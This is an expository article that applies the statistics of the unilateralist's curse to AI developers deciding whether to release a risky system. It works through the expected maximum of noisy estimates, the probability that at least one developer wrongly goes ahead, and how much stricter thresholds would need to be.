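# The most optimistic of many noisy AI risk estimates: expected size and chance of crossing an action threshold

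## What is being calculated, and where does the question come from?

The unilateralist's curse applies to actions that any one member of a group can take alone. If the members each judge such an action for themselves, with some error, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them approves. Harmful actions therefore go ahead too often, even when everyone means well. Releasing a dangerous AI system could be an action of this kind. Suppose five developers assess the same system, and four think it too dangerous to release. The fifth weighs much the same evidence, decides that the benefits are worth the danger, and releases it.

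An unsafe AI system can be released even if no developer is reckless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect even those who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. They describe this as one of several dangers of an AI race but don't quantify it. To do so, we need to know how many developers can act alone, how widely their judgments scatter around the truth, and how far the system actually falls short of being safe enough. We can then calculate how optimistic the most optimistic judgment will be on average, and how likely it is to be optimistic enough to lead to a wrongful release.

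The name and the mathematics come from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Its examples are not about AI. In one, any of twenty nations could cool the earth by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges the benefits greater than the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops. In a historical example, the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A decision is not a mistake merely because others declined to take it, though. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine also acted unilaterally when they pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments had kept secret, and Bostrom and colleagues think it is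 perhaps too soon to call that decision wrong.

### The model and its assumptions

In the model, N actors each consider the same initiative. It has a true value V*, which is positive if the world would be better for it and negative if the world would be worse, and none of the actors knows V*. Each has only an estimate:

estimate = V* + error

Each actor then follows the naive rule, which is to go ahead exactly when one's own estimate is above zero. Now let V* be negative, so that the right outcome is for nobody to act. An actor goes wrong if the error is big enough to lift the estimate from V* past zero, that is, if the error exceeds −V*. Write F(d) for the probability that an error is no larger than d. A single actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. In every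 other case somebody acts:

P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The chance that every actor holds back is the chance for one actor raised to the power N, so it falls as N grows. If each of five actors correctly holds back nine times in ten, all five hold back only 59% of the time. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, that the probability of a wrongful act approaches 1 as N grows, with one exception. If errors have an upper limit and V* is further below zero than that limit, nobody makes a large enough mistake to act, and the probability stays at zero for any N.

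Underestimates matter much less than overestimates. If V* is positive, the group misses out only when all N actors underestimate the initiative badly enough to refuse it, and this becomes less likely as N grows. An overly cautious developer therefore does little harm while others can still act, but they cannot make up for one that is too optimistic.

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The initiative has one true value, the same whoever undertakes it.
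- Any actor can go ahead alone, the others cannot prevent it, and it matters only whether at least one does so.
- The actors' errors are independent of one another.
- All errors come from the same distribution, which is centred on zero, so that the actors as a group lean neither towards optimism nor towards pessimism.
- Every actor cares only about the common good.
- Every actor follows the naive rule and makes no allowance for the others.
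- The number of actors, N, is fixed, and each of them judges once.

Several of these assumptions are plainly too simple, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the endnotes of their 2013 paper. Real actors are likely to share some of their information, to start from different prior beliefs, and to be unsure how many others there are. A general bias towards optimism would make even a single actor dangerous, but Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from the curse. A general bias towards pessimism could offset the curse for a while but not abolish it, because as long as some errors can still push an estimate above zero, the chance of a wrongful act keeps growing with N. Self-interested actors may also gain from something that is bad for everyone else, or overestimate their private gain. Assuming good motives isolates the effect of error alone, and one can accept the result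 without believing that AI companies are altruists.

The list omits irreversibility because the problem remains, in a milder form, even when others can undo the action. Undoing it takes effort, and the harm may come before anyone notices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for a race in which the actors most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. That problem comes more from strategy than from error.

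### Normal errors and the gap

Calculating numbers from the formula requires choosing F, the distribution of the errors. The usual choice, also used in the 2016 paper's worked cases, is the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which large errors are rarer than small ones. Its mean, here zero, is the centre of the curve. Its standard deviation, written σ and called noise from here on, measures the spread. About 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

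The cumulative distribution function, Φ(z), gives the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is no higher than z. It is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. Half of all draws fall below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Φ(1) is about 0.841 and Φ(2) is about 0.977.

In an invented example with the same five developers, the true value of releasing the system is −1, the noise is 1, and the five estimates, from lowest to highest, are −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.3. Statisticians call these sorted values order statistics. The lowest is the first order statistic, and the highest, the maximum, is the last. The average of the five is −0.94, very near the true value, while the maximum is 1.3 above the true value. The maximum is also the only estimate above zero, so the developer who made it releases the system.

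Here, a higher estimate always means a more optimistic one. Risk is usually stated the other way round, which doesn't change the reasoning. A developer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% is more optimistic than one who puts it at 10%, so the decisive estimate is the lowest of the N, and a developer goes ahead when its estimate falls below some acceptable level.

Nor does the action threshold have to be zero. A cautious developer might demand a clear margin of benefit before release. What matters is the distance from the true value up to the threshold, measured against the noise:

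z = (threshold − V*) / σ

This is the gap. In the example it is (0 − (−1)) / 1 = 1, and a single developer wrongly crosses the threshold with probability 1 − Φ(1), or about 16%. If the system and the threshold stay the same but the assessments become twice as noisy, the gap halves to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 31%. Poor measurement thus has the same effect as a system that is closer to being acceptable, or a threshold that is less strict. With normal errors and a common threshold, the formula for N developers becomes:

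P(at least one crosses) = 1 − Φ(z)^N

### How large, and how likely

The expected size of the most optimistic estimate is a different quantity from its chance of crossing the threshold, though the two are easily confused. The expected size is an average. Over many repetitions, the largest of N estimates exceeds the truth by an average of σm_N, where σ is the noise and m_N is the expected maximum. For five developers, m_N is a little over 1. The threshold's position affects the probability of crossing it but not m_N.

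The expected size and the chance of crossing the threshold both come from the distribution of the maximum. With errors measured in units of σ, the largest of N errors is below x exactly when all N are. Each error is below x with probability Φ(x), so the largest is below x with probability Φ(x)^N.

One developer's error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the area under the curve to the right of the gap z is the chance that this developer wrongly goes ahead. The largest of five errors follows a narrower curve that sits further to the right and has a longer tail on its right side than on its left. The mean of this second curve is m_N, and the area under it to the right of z is the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead. Adding developers moves the curve to the right, which raises both m_N and that chance. If z equals m_N, the chance for five developers is 48%, slightly under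 one half because of the longer right tail.

Away from that point, the expected size of the top overestimate can be a poor guide to the chance of a harmful release, because an overestimate does harm only when the estimate crosses the release threshold and the true value does not. If the system is so dangerous that the gap is 4, the most optimistic of five developers' estimates is still too high by a little over one standard deviation on average, but the chance that any of them releases the system is only about 1 in 6,000. If the system is good enough to release, the top estimate is still too high on average, but this does no harm because release was the right decision anyway.

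### Juries and auctions

Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse, in which more judges make things worse, as in a sense the obverse of the better-known jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. They word the theorem a little loosely, as a claim about a group's average estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The claim about averages is also true, but for a different reason. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of N estimates has a standard deviation of only σ/√N.

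With a gap of 1, a single developer makes the right decision 84% of the time. Five such developers get it right 97% of the time if they take a majority vote, and nearly 99% of the time if they average their estimates and act on the result. If each acts on its own estimate, the right outcome requires all five to hold back, which happens 42% of the time. Five assessments contain more information than one, but when each developer can act alone, the outcome depends only on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from the truth when there are more developers. Requiring all five to agree would make the outcome depend on the most pessimistic estimate and block too many good initiatives. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be mistakes of this sort.

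The unilateralist's curse has the same statistical structure as the winner's curse, which economists had already studied in auctions. When an object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows exactly how much, the winning bidder tends to have overestimated its value. In both cases, the highest of several noisy estimates decides what happens. But bidders want to profit from the purchase, while the actors in the 2016 model want whatever is best for everyone.

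Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971, in bids for drilling rights. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still profit. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. The two versions differ much as an estimate that is too high differs from one that is high enough to cause a bad decision.

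Thaler also reports an experiment that bears on the assumption of unbiased errors. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among MBA students in Boston, selling jars of coins and other small objects that were each worth $8, which the students did not know. The students' estimates were too low on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

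## How far above the truth is the most optimistic of N estimates?

The most optimistic of N estimates exceeds the truth by the largest of the N errors. The typical size of that error depends on N, the noise σ and the shape of the error distribution.

The largest of N errors with standard deviation σ averages σ × m_N, where m_N is the average when the standard deviation is 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing m_N, uses the example of five draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Since m_5 is 1.163, the largest of the five averages 10 + 2 × 1.163, or about 12.33.

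### From the distribution of the maximum to its average

The largest of N independent errors, M, has the cumulative distribution function Φ(x)^N, as we saw. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025) points out in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* that the same step works for any distribution, not only the normal. The cumulative distribution function of the maximum of N independent draws is that of a single draw raised to the power N.

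To get an average we need the density of M, the height of its curve at each x, which is the derivative of Φ(x)^N. Write φ(x) for the height of the ordinary bell curve, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which is the derivative of Φ(x). Then:

density of M at x = N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1)

The factor φ(x) stands for one particular error landing at x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 errors all fall below it. The factor N is there because any of the errors could be the largest. Multiplying the density by x and adding up over all x gives the average:

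m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, with x running from −∞ to ∞

For N = 1 the integral is zero, because a lone developer's estimate is right on average. With N developers, each estimate is still right on average. The excess comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate, which is likely to have a large positive error.

Two estimates can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers a and b is their midpoint plus half the distance between them, (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. The midpoint of two errors averages zero. Their difference is normal with standard deviation √2, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average distance is therefore 2/√π, and half of it is

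m_2 = 1/√π ≈ 0.564

With just two developers, the decisive estimate, which is the more optimistic one, is on average more than half a standard deviation too high, even if the second developer is no more prone to optimism than the first.

The integral gives the same answer and goes a little further. Because xφ(x) is minus the derivative of φ(x), integrating by parts turns the formula into

m_N = N(N−1) ∫ φ(x)² Φ(x)^(N−2) dx

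For N = 2, the factor with Φ disappears and the integral of φ(x)² is 1/(2√π), which gives 1/√π again. For N = 3, the remaining Φ(x) averages one half because φ(x)² is symmetric about zero, so m_3 = 3/(2√π), or about 0.846. For larger N, it is sensible to evaluate the integral by computer.

### The bound √(2 ln N)

The usual quick approximation for m_N is √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is an upper bound, and the proof is short. Let λ be any positive number.

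1. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and here it means that exp(λm_N) is at most the average of exp(λM).
2. exp(λM) is the largest of the N numbers exp(λ × error). All of them are positive, so the largest is at most their sum.
3. For a single standard normal error, exp(λ × error) averages exp(λ²/2). The sum has N such terms, so exp(λm_N) ≤ N exp(λ²/2).
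4. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives m_N ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2.

The last line holds for every positive λ, so we may choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is λ = √(2 ln N), at which the two terms are equal and add up to √(2 ln N). Hence:

m_N ≤ √(2 ln N)

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent. Step 3 only needs each error to be standard normal on its own, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the errors are related. Nobel (2023) states this explicitly in the lecture slides *Gaussian Extreme Values*. If two developers' errors are always equal and opposite, the larger error is the absolute value of either one, which averages √(2/π), or 0.798. This is higher than the average of 0.564 for independent errors but still well under the bound of 1.177. If the two developers always make the same error, the average falls to zero.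 Correlations between these extremes need a separate calculation.

If the errors are independent, the ratio of m_N to the bound √(2 ln N) tends to 1 as N grows. For any c slightly below 1, a single error exceeds c√(2 ln N) with a probability of roughly N^(−c²), because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The expected number of the N errors above that level is therefore roughly N^(1−c²), which grows without limit. With enough independent errors, at least one is almost certain to exceed c√(2 ln N), however close c is to 1. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks in networks, concludes that for normal variables independence is asymptotically the worst case for the expected maximum.

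### Exact values

"In the limit" means for enormous N, but the number of organisations able to build a given AI system is not enormous. The table compares the bound with exact values computed by numerical integration.

| N | m_N | √(2 ln N) | Bound too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 109% |
| 3 | 0.846 | 1.482 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.794 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.146 | 39% |
| 12 | 1.629 | 2.229 | 37% |
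| 20 | 1.867 | 2.448 | 31% |
| 22 | 1.910 | 2.486 | 30% |
| 50 | 2.249 | 2.797 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 21% |

Used as an estimate, the familiar formula overstates the expected excess by about 40% with ten developers and by more than half with five. The error shrinks very slowly as N grows, and is still 11% at N = 10,000 and 6% at a billion, according to the exact values in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* by DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014).

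Su Jianlin finds the formula √(2 ln N) surprisingly accurate given how short its proof is, and reports a simulation with 4,096 draws in which the maximum averaged 3.63, compared with the formula's bound of 4.08. DasGupta and colleagues want statisticians to stop using it as an approximation unless N is "fantastically large", and they are plainly right when N is a handful of developers. The formula's error can matter even at N = 10,000. DasGupta and colleagues simulated a search for 60 weak signals among 10,000 noisy measurements, using √(2 ln N) as the cut-off between signal and noise. This cut-off detected about 6 of the 60 on average. Lower cut-offs, closer to the true size of the largest noise, detected as many as 14 but produced more false alarms.

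At N = 10 the bound is 0.61 too high. Only about a quarter of that excess comes from replacing the maximum by the sum in step 2. The rest comes from Jensen's inequality in step 1, because the average of exp(λM) weights rare, very large values of M much more heavily than m_N does.

### Better approximations

We can correct the bound by finding the level that, on average, one of the N errors exceeds. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) calls this level the typical value of the maximum. For normal errors, it is the x that solves N(1 − Φ(x)) = 1.

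Far out in the tail, 1 − Φ(x) is close to φ(x)/x. Putting this into the equation and taking logarithms gives

x² ≈ 2 ln N − 2 ln x − ln 2π

The leading term is 2 ln N, so x is √(2 ln N) to a first approximation, which is the familiar formula again. Substituting that value for x inside the small term 2 ln x turns the right-hand side into 2 ln N − ln ln N − ln 4π. Taking the square root, and keeping only the first correction, gives a typical value of

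√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N))

The average of M is somewhat higher than this, because the maximum can stray further above its typical value than below it. Suppose we raise the level by a small amount t/√(2 ln N). The tail beyond it then shrinks by a factor of about e^(−t), so on average e^(−t) of the N errors still exceed the new level. The chance that none of them does is (1 − e^(−t)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−t)) as N grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution. Its mean is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so the average of M lies about 0.577/√(2 ln N) above the typical value. Altogether:

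m_N ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) + 0.577/√(2 ln N)

At N = 10 the three terms are 2.146, −0.784 and 0.269, which add up to 1.63. This is 6% above the exact value of 1.539, whereas the uncorrected formula is 39% above it. The expansion is still inaccurate for two or three developers because it assumes that ln N is large.

Other approximations start from a normal quantile. Φ⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The typical value is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and the task is to find a probability that gives the mean instead:

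- Gunnar Blom's formula of 1958 is Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25)).
- Chen and Tyler's formula of 1999 is Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)).
- DasGupta and colleagues recommend Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.561/N), where 0.561 is e raised to the power of minus Euler's constant.

A fourth option needs only two logarithms. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for any N from 2 to 100 million. The formula fits well, though the fourth power has no obvious meaning.

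| | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact m_N | 1.163 | 1.539 | 2.508 |
| √(2 ln N) | 1.794 | 2.146 | 3.035 |
| Corrected expansion | 1.278 | 1.631 | 2.556 |
| Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.561/N) | 1.214 | 1.588 | 2.535 |
| Blom | 1.180 | 1.547 | 2.499 |
| Chen and Tyler | 1.173 | 1.537 | 2.489 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1.172 | 1.543 | 2.504 |

For the numbers of developers that matter here, the last three formulas are all within 0.02 of the exact value, and nobody knows σ nearly that precisely. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the average error of Chen and Tyler's formula at about 0.02 standard deviations for N up to 1,000. The same page finds that Blom's formula is better below about N = 48. Above that, Gustav Elfving's version, which replaces 0.375 with π/8, is better. There is little reason to use any of these formulas for small N if a table of exact values is available,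 but they are convenient in a spreadsheet.

An approximation can err in either direction, and sometimes one wants a guarantee that m_N is no larger than a certain figure. DasGupta and colleagues prove several such bounds that hold for every N from 7 upwards, and not only in the limit. Their starting point is an inequality due to Lai and Robbins. Choose any level a. The largest error cannot exceed a plus the sum of the amounts by which the individual errors exceed a, so the average of the first cannot exceed the average of the second. With z now standing for the typical value Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), they derive

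m_N ≤ z + 2z/(2z² + 1)

This gives 1.88 at N = 10 and 2.72 at N = 100, both tighter than √(2 ln N). Evaluating the Lai–Robbins inequality exactly at a = z reduces it to Nφ(z), which is tighter still, at 1.76 and 2.67. Like the proof with Jensen's inequality, that argument doesn't need independence.

The bound that DasGupta and colleagues feature most prominently needs no normal quantiles:

m_N ≤ √(2 ln N) − (ln 4π + ln ln N − 2) / (2√(2 ln N)) + 1.5(ln 4π + ln ln N) / (2 ln N)^(3/2)

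This bound is a bad choice when N is small, because its last term is then large. At N = 10 it is 2.34, which is looser than √(2 ln N), the simple formula it was meant to replace. It becomes the tighter of the two only from about N = 26.

### How slowly the excess grows

The expected maximum rises fastest over the first few developers. Going from one developer to two adds 0.564, and further doublings to 4, 8, 16 and 32 add 0.465, 0.394, 0.342 and 0.304. Going from one developer to four raises the expected maximum slightly more than going from ten to a hundred.

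It takes four estimates for the expected maximum to exceed the truth by more than one standard deviation (σ), about 27 for two and roughly 450 for three. With ten developers, the highest estimate is on average 1.539σ too high, and raising that by one more σ takes about 109 developers in total.

The gap grows slowly with N because the tail of the normal distribution thins at an accelerating rate, so each further step outwards requires multiplying the number of draws by a larger factor. In the corrected expansion, N appears only inside logarithms, and the leading term grows as the square root of log N.

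Miscounting the developers therefore has a limited effect on the estimated excess. If the true number is 20 and we assume 10, we understate m_N by 0.33, or less than a fifth. An error in σ matters more because the excess is proportional to it, so assuming half the true σ gives half the true excess. Halving the noise in ten developers' assessments lowers the expected excess from 1.54 to 0.77 times the original σ, about the same as cutting the number of developers from ten to three without changing the noise. With the noise halved, it would take more than 500 developers to bring the excess back to its original size.

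### How far a single case can stray from the average

Developers assess a particular AI system only once or a few times, and in any one case the gap between the top estimate and the truth may be much smaller or much larger than σm_N.

M stays below its median x half the time, so Φ(x)^N = 1/2, and the median is exactly Φ⁻¹(2^(−1/N)). Replacing 1/2 with another probability gives any other percentile, and using 0.05 and 0.95 gives the range that contains the largest error nine times in ten. The standard deviations in the third column of figures below come from another fitted formula by Balakrishnan and colleagues, 0.5675 − 0.4205 arctan(0.5556(ln ln N − 0.9148)).

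| N | Mean (m_N) | Median | Standard deviation | Range, nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.83 | −0.76 to 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.12 to 2.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 to 2.57 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.82 | 0.53 | 1.08 to 2.80 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 0.46 | 1.57 to 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 0.43 | 1.89 to 3.28 |

With ten developers, the most optimistic estimate is usually between two-thirds of a standard deviation and two and a half standard deviations too high. Even if σ were known perfectly, the average of 1.54 standard deviations would be only a rough guide to any single case.

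Occasional very large errors give the distribution a longer right tail and raise its mean slightly above its median, so the top estimate is more often below σm_N than above it. For ten developers, the most likely value is lower than the median, at about 1.42.

The most optimistic of the N estimates can also be too pessimistic, but only if every error is negative, which has probability 1/2^N. That probability is 25% with two developers, about 3% with five, and about 0.1% with ten.

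As N grows, the range moves upwards and narrows. An individual estimate has a standard deviation of 1 in these units, while the largest of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59. The most optimistic view in a large group is therefore more predictable than any one member's view, but it is reliably too optimistic. Pruszczyk and Schehr show that for normal errors the spread around the typical value shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√(2 ln N). The spread shrinks as slowly as the average grows, and with a hundred estimates it is still nearly half of its value for one.

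The same narrowing explains why, as Nobel's slides show, the chance that M exceeds √(2 ln N) tends to zero as N grows, even though the ratio of M's average to that level tends to 1. The level stays slightly above the average, and M varies less and less around that average. This convergence is also slow, with the chance falling only from about 15% for ten estimates to 11% for a hundred.

### Errors that are not normal

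All these figures assume that errors follow a normal distribution, but the maximum depends on the far right tail, the part of the distribution we can learn least about from data. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, notes that human height is normally distributed only to within two or three standard deviations of the mean, so a forecaster who assumes normality beyond that underestimates the heights of the tallest people. Pruszczyk and Schehr work out how the typical maximum grows with N for different tails. If errors have an upper limit, the maximum levels off just below it. If the tail falls exponentially, the maximum grows like ln N, so each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount. If the density falls like 1/x^(α+1), the maximum grows like N^(1/α), so with α = 3, eight times as many estimates make it twice as large. The shape may matter little for small groups.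 If errors have standard deviation 1, the largest of ten averages 1.42 when they are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, 1.54 when they are normal, and 1.58 when they follow a two-sided exponential curve. With a hundred estimates, the averages are 1.70, 2.51 and 3.18. Very heavy tails make a large difference with fewer estimates. Under the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with α = 1, the largest error has no finite average. Half of all standard Cauchy errors lie between −1 and 1, yet DasGupta and colleagues calculate that the median of the largest of 50 is 23.1, where normal errors with the same middle half would give 3.3.

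## How likely is it that at least one developer goes ahead wrongly?

With normal errors and a gap of z, a single developer who follows the naive rule wrongly goes ahead with probability

p = 1 − Φ(z)

If the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one goes ahead with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − Φ(z)^N

| Gap (z) | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 |
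|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 87.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 24.1% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.40% | 0.67% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The gap matters more than the number of developers. Widening it from 1 to 2 divides p by about 7, and widening it from 2 to 3 divides p by about 17. The chance that at least one of seventeen developers goes ahead wrongly at a gap of 3 is therefore about the same as the chance that a single developer does at a gap of 2. For twelve developers at a gap of 1, halving the noise doubles the gap and lowers P from 87% to 24%.

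Rendall and colleagues liken a race between several competing powers to global Russian roulette. At a gap of 1, p is 15.9%, close to the 16.7% chance that a revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires. At a gap of 3, the revolver would need about 740 chambers to match p.

### From proportional growth to near certainty

How P grows with N depends on the size of Np, which is the average number of developers who wrongly cross the threshold. Zapata (2025), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema*, uses a short piece of algebra that makes the connection clear. For any number u,

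1 − u^N = (1 − u)(1 + u + u² + … + u^(N−1))

Let u = Φ(z). Then 1 − u is p, and the long factor has N terms, none larger than 1, so P cannot exceed Np. If Np is small, all the terms are close to 1, so P is close to Np and doubling the number of developers very nearly doubles P. With 22 developers and a gap of 3, for example, Np is 2.97% and P is 2.93%.

Np rises well above P once it becomes common for several developers to err at the same time, because Np counts each of them and P counts the occasion only once. With 22 developers and a gap of 2, Np is 50% but P is 40%. With 12 developers and a gap of 1, Np is 1.9, which is too large to be a probability. For small p, P ≈ 1 − e^(−Np), which gives 63% when Np is 1 and 95% when Np is 3.

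Doubling N squares the chance that nobody acts, so P becomes P(2 − P). A 5% chance rises to 9.75%, a 50% chance to 75%, and a 90% chance only to 99%.

One more developer changes the outcome only if all the others hold back. At a gap of 1, the 22nd developer adds 0.4 percentage points to P, because at least one of the other 21 almost always goes ahead. At a gap of 3, the 22nd adds 0.13 points, almost as much as the first. Persuading one of the 22 to leave the field therefore barely reduces the risk if the system is only a little below the threshold. If the system is far below it, one departure cuts the risk by about 1/22, but that risk is much smaller to begin with.

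### The examples in the 2016 paper

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the formula with normal errors, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero. With V* at −1, they report that the chance of a wrongful act passes 50% at four actors. But Φ(1)^4 is 0.501, so four actors give 49.9%, and passing 50% takes five. They also fix the number of actors at five, vary V*, and place the 50% point near −1. Solving Φ(−V*)^5 = 1/2 gives V* = −1.13. These differences are too small to matter for their argument.

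With five actors, the probability P that at least one goes ahead rises steeply with V*, from 0.7% at V* = −3 to 11% at −2, 58% at −1 and 84% at −0.5. At zero, where acting is neither good nor bad, P is 97%, because each actor is as likely to go ahead as not and it is rare for all five to hold back.

When everyone follows the naive rule, the average outcome is V* × P, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the endnotes to their working paper. With five actors, the average loss is 0.42 at V* = −0.5, 0.58 at −1, 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3. It peaks very near −1, at more than three times the worst average loss that a lone actor can cause. The loss is smaller on either side of the peak because mildly harmful initiatives usually go ahead but do little damage, and very harmful ones hardly ever go ahead.

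If the noise grows in proportion to the stakes, a worse AI system is just as likely to go ahead. When V* and σ are both multiplied by a thousand, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is still 58%, but the loss is a thousand times greater. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives a reason to expect something like this for rare disasters. There is little data about them, so assessments rely heavily on models, and different actors reach very different views.

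### As the number of developers grows without limit

In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give a two-line proof that P tends to 1 unless errors are bounded. If F(−V*) = 1, no error can be large enough to cause a wrongful act, so P = 1 − 1^N = 0 for every N. Otherwise F(−V*) < 1, so its Nth power shrinks toward 0 as N grows, and P rises toward 1.

Normal errors have no upper limit, so P always tends to 1 as the number of developers grows. Real errors may well have a limit, but we can rarely tell. If errors again fall evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, nobody ever goes ahead at a gap of 2, whereas with normal errors at least one of 22 developers does so 40% of the time. At a gap of 1, evenly spread errors make going ahead more likely than normal errors do, and at least one of five developers goes ahead 69% of the time instead of 58%. A two-sided exponential curve has thicker tails than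 a normal curve, and with it the chance that at least one of 22 developers goes ahead at a gap of 3 is 15% instead of 2.9%. The shape of the errors made little difference to the expected maximum for small groups, but at wide gaps it can change P severalfold.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives no idea of how many developers it takes. Solving the formula for N does:

N = ln(1 − P) / ln Φ(z)

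Rounded up to whole developers, and to the nearest hundred in the last row, this gives the number needed for P to reach each level:

| Gap (z) | P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 11 | 44 |
| 2 | 5 | 31 | 131 |
| 3 | 78 | 514 | 2,218 |
| 4 | 3,300 | 21,900 | 94,600 |

At a gap of 5, it takes about 2.4 million developers for P to reach 50%. Since p is at most φ(z)/z, P is at most Nφ(z)/z, a bound that Zapata also proves. φ(z) shrinks like e^(−z²/2), so N has to grow roughly like e^(z²/2) to keep P at 50%. For 22 developers at a gap of 5, the bound puts P below 1 in 150,000. Zapata warns against using the Gumbel limit this far out in the tail, where it greatly overstates P. For 22 developers at a gap of 4, the limit gives 0.37%, while the exact value is 0.07%.

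Armstrong writes that if most cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, it would become "almost certain" that one of them did. If "almost certain" means 95%, the claim holds for a few thousand independent cities up to a gap of 3, but not at a gap of 4. With a few dozen actors, it already fails at a gap of 2.

Armstrong doesn't expect a city to act alone in practice, because states negotiate over such things and the negotiations bring out what each state knows. In many fields, later checks also catch optimists' mistakes. A researcher who overrates a promising malaria molecule does little harm, since the drug still has to pass many stages of testing. If each wrongful decision gets past review with probability q, independently of the others, pq replaces p in the formula. With five developers and a gap of 1, a review that stops nine in ten wrongful releases lowers P from 58% to under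 8%, which is less than the probability for one developer without review. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing: for rare extreme risks, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. In 2016 Armstrong put future AI, though not the AI of the time, in all three groups.

### How much stricter would each developer have to be?

Suppose N developers want the group to be no more likely to go wrong than one developer was under the original threshold. Each must then move to a wider gap z′ that satisfies Φ(z′)^N = Φ(z), so

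z′ = Φ⁻¹(Φ(z)^(1/N))

For twelve developers starting from a gap of 1, the twelfth root of 0.8413 is 0.9857, and z′ is 2.19. Each developer's own chance of a wrongful release has to fall from 15.9% to 1.4%. Other cases work the same way:

| Original gap | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.08 |
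| 3 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.69 | 3.84 |

Statisticians make the same adjustment, called the Šidák correction, when they run many tests at once and want to limit the chance of even one false alarm. Zbyněk Šidák published it in 1967. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides p by N. For the twelve developers it gives a slightly stricter gap of 2.22, and it keeps P within the limit even if the errors are not independent.

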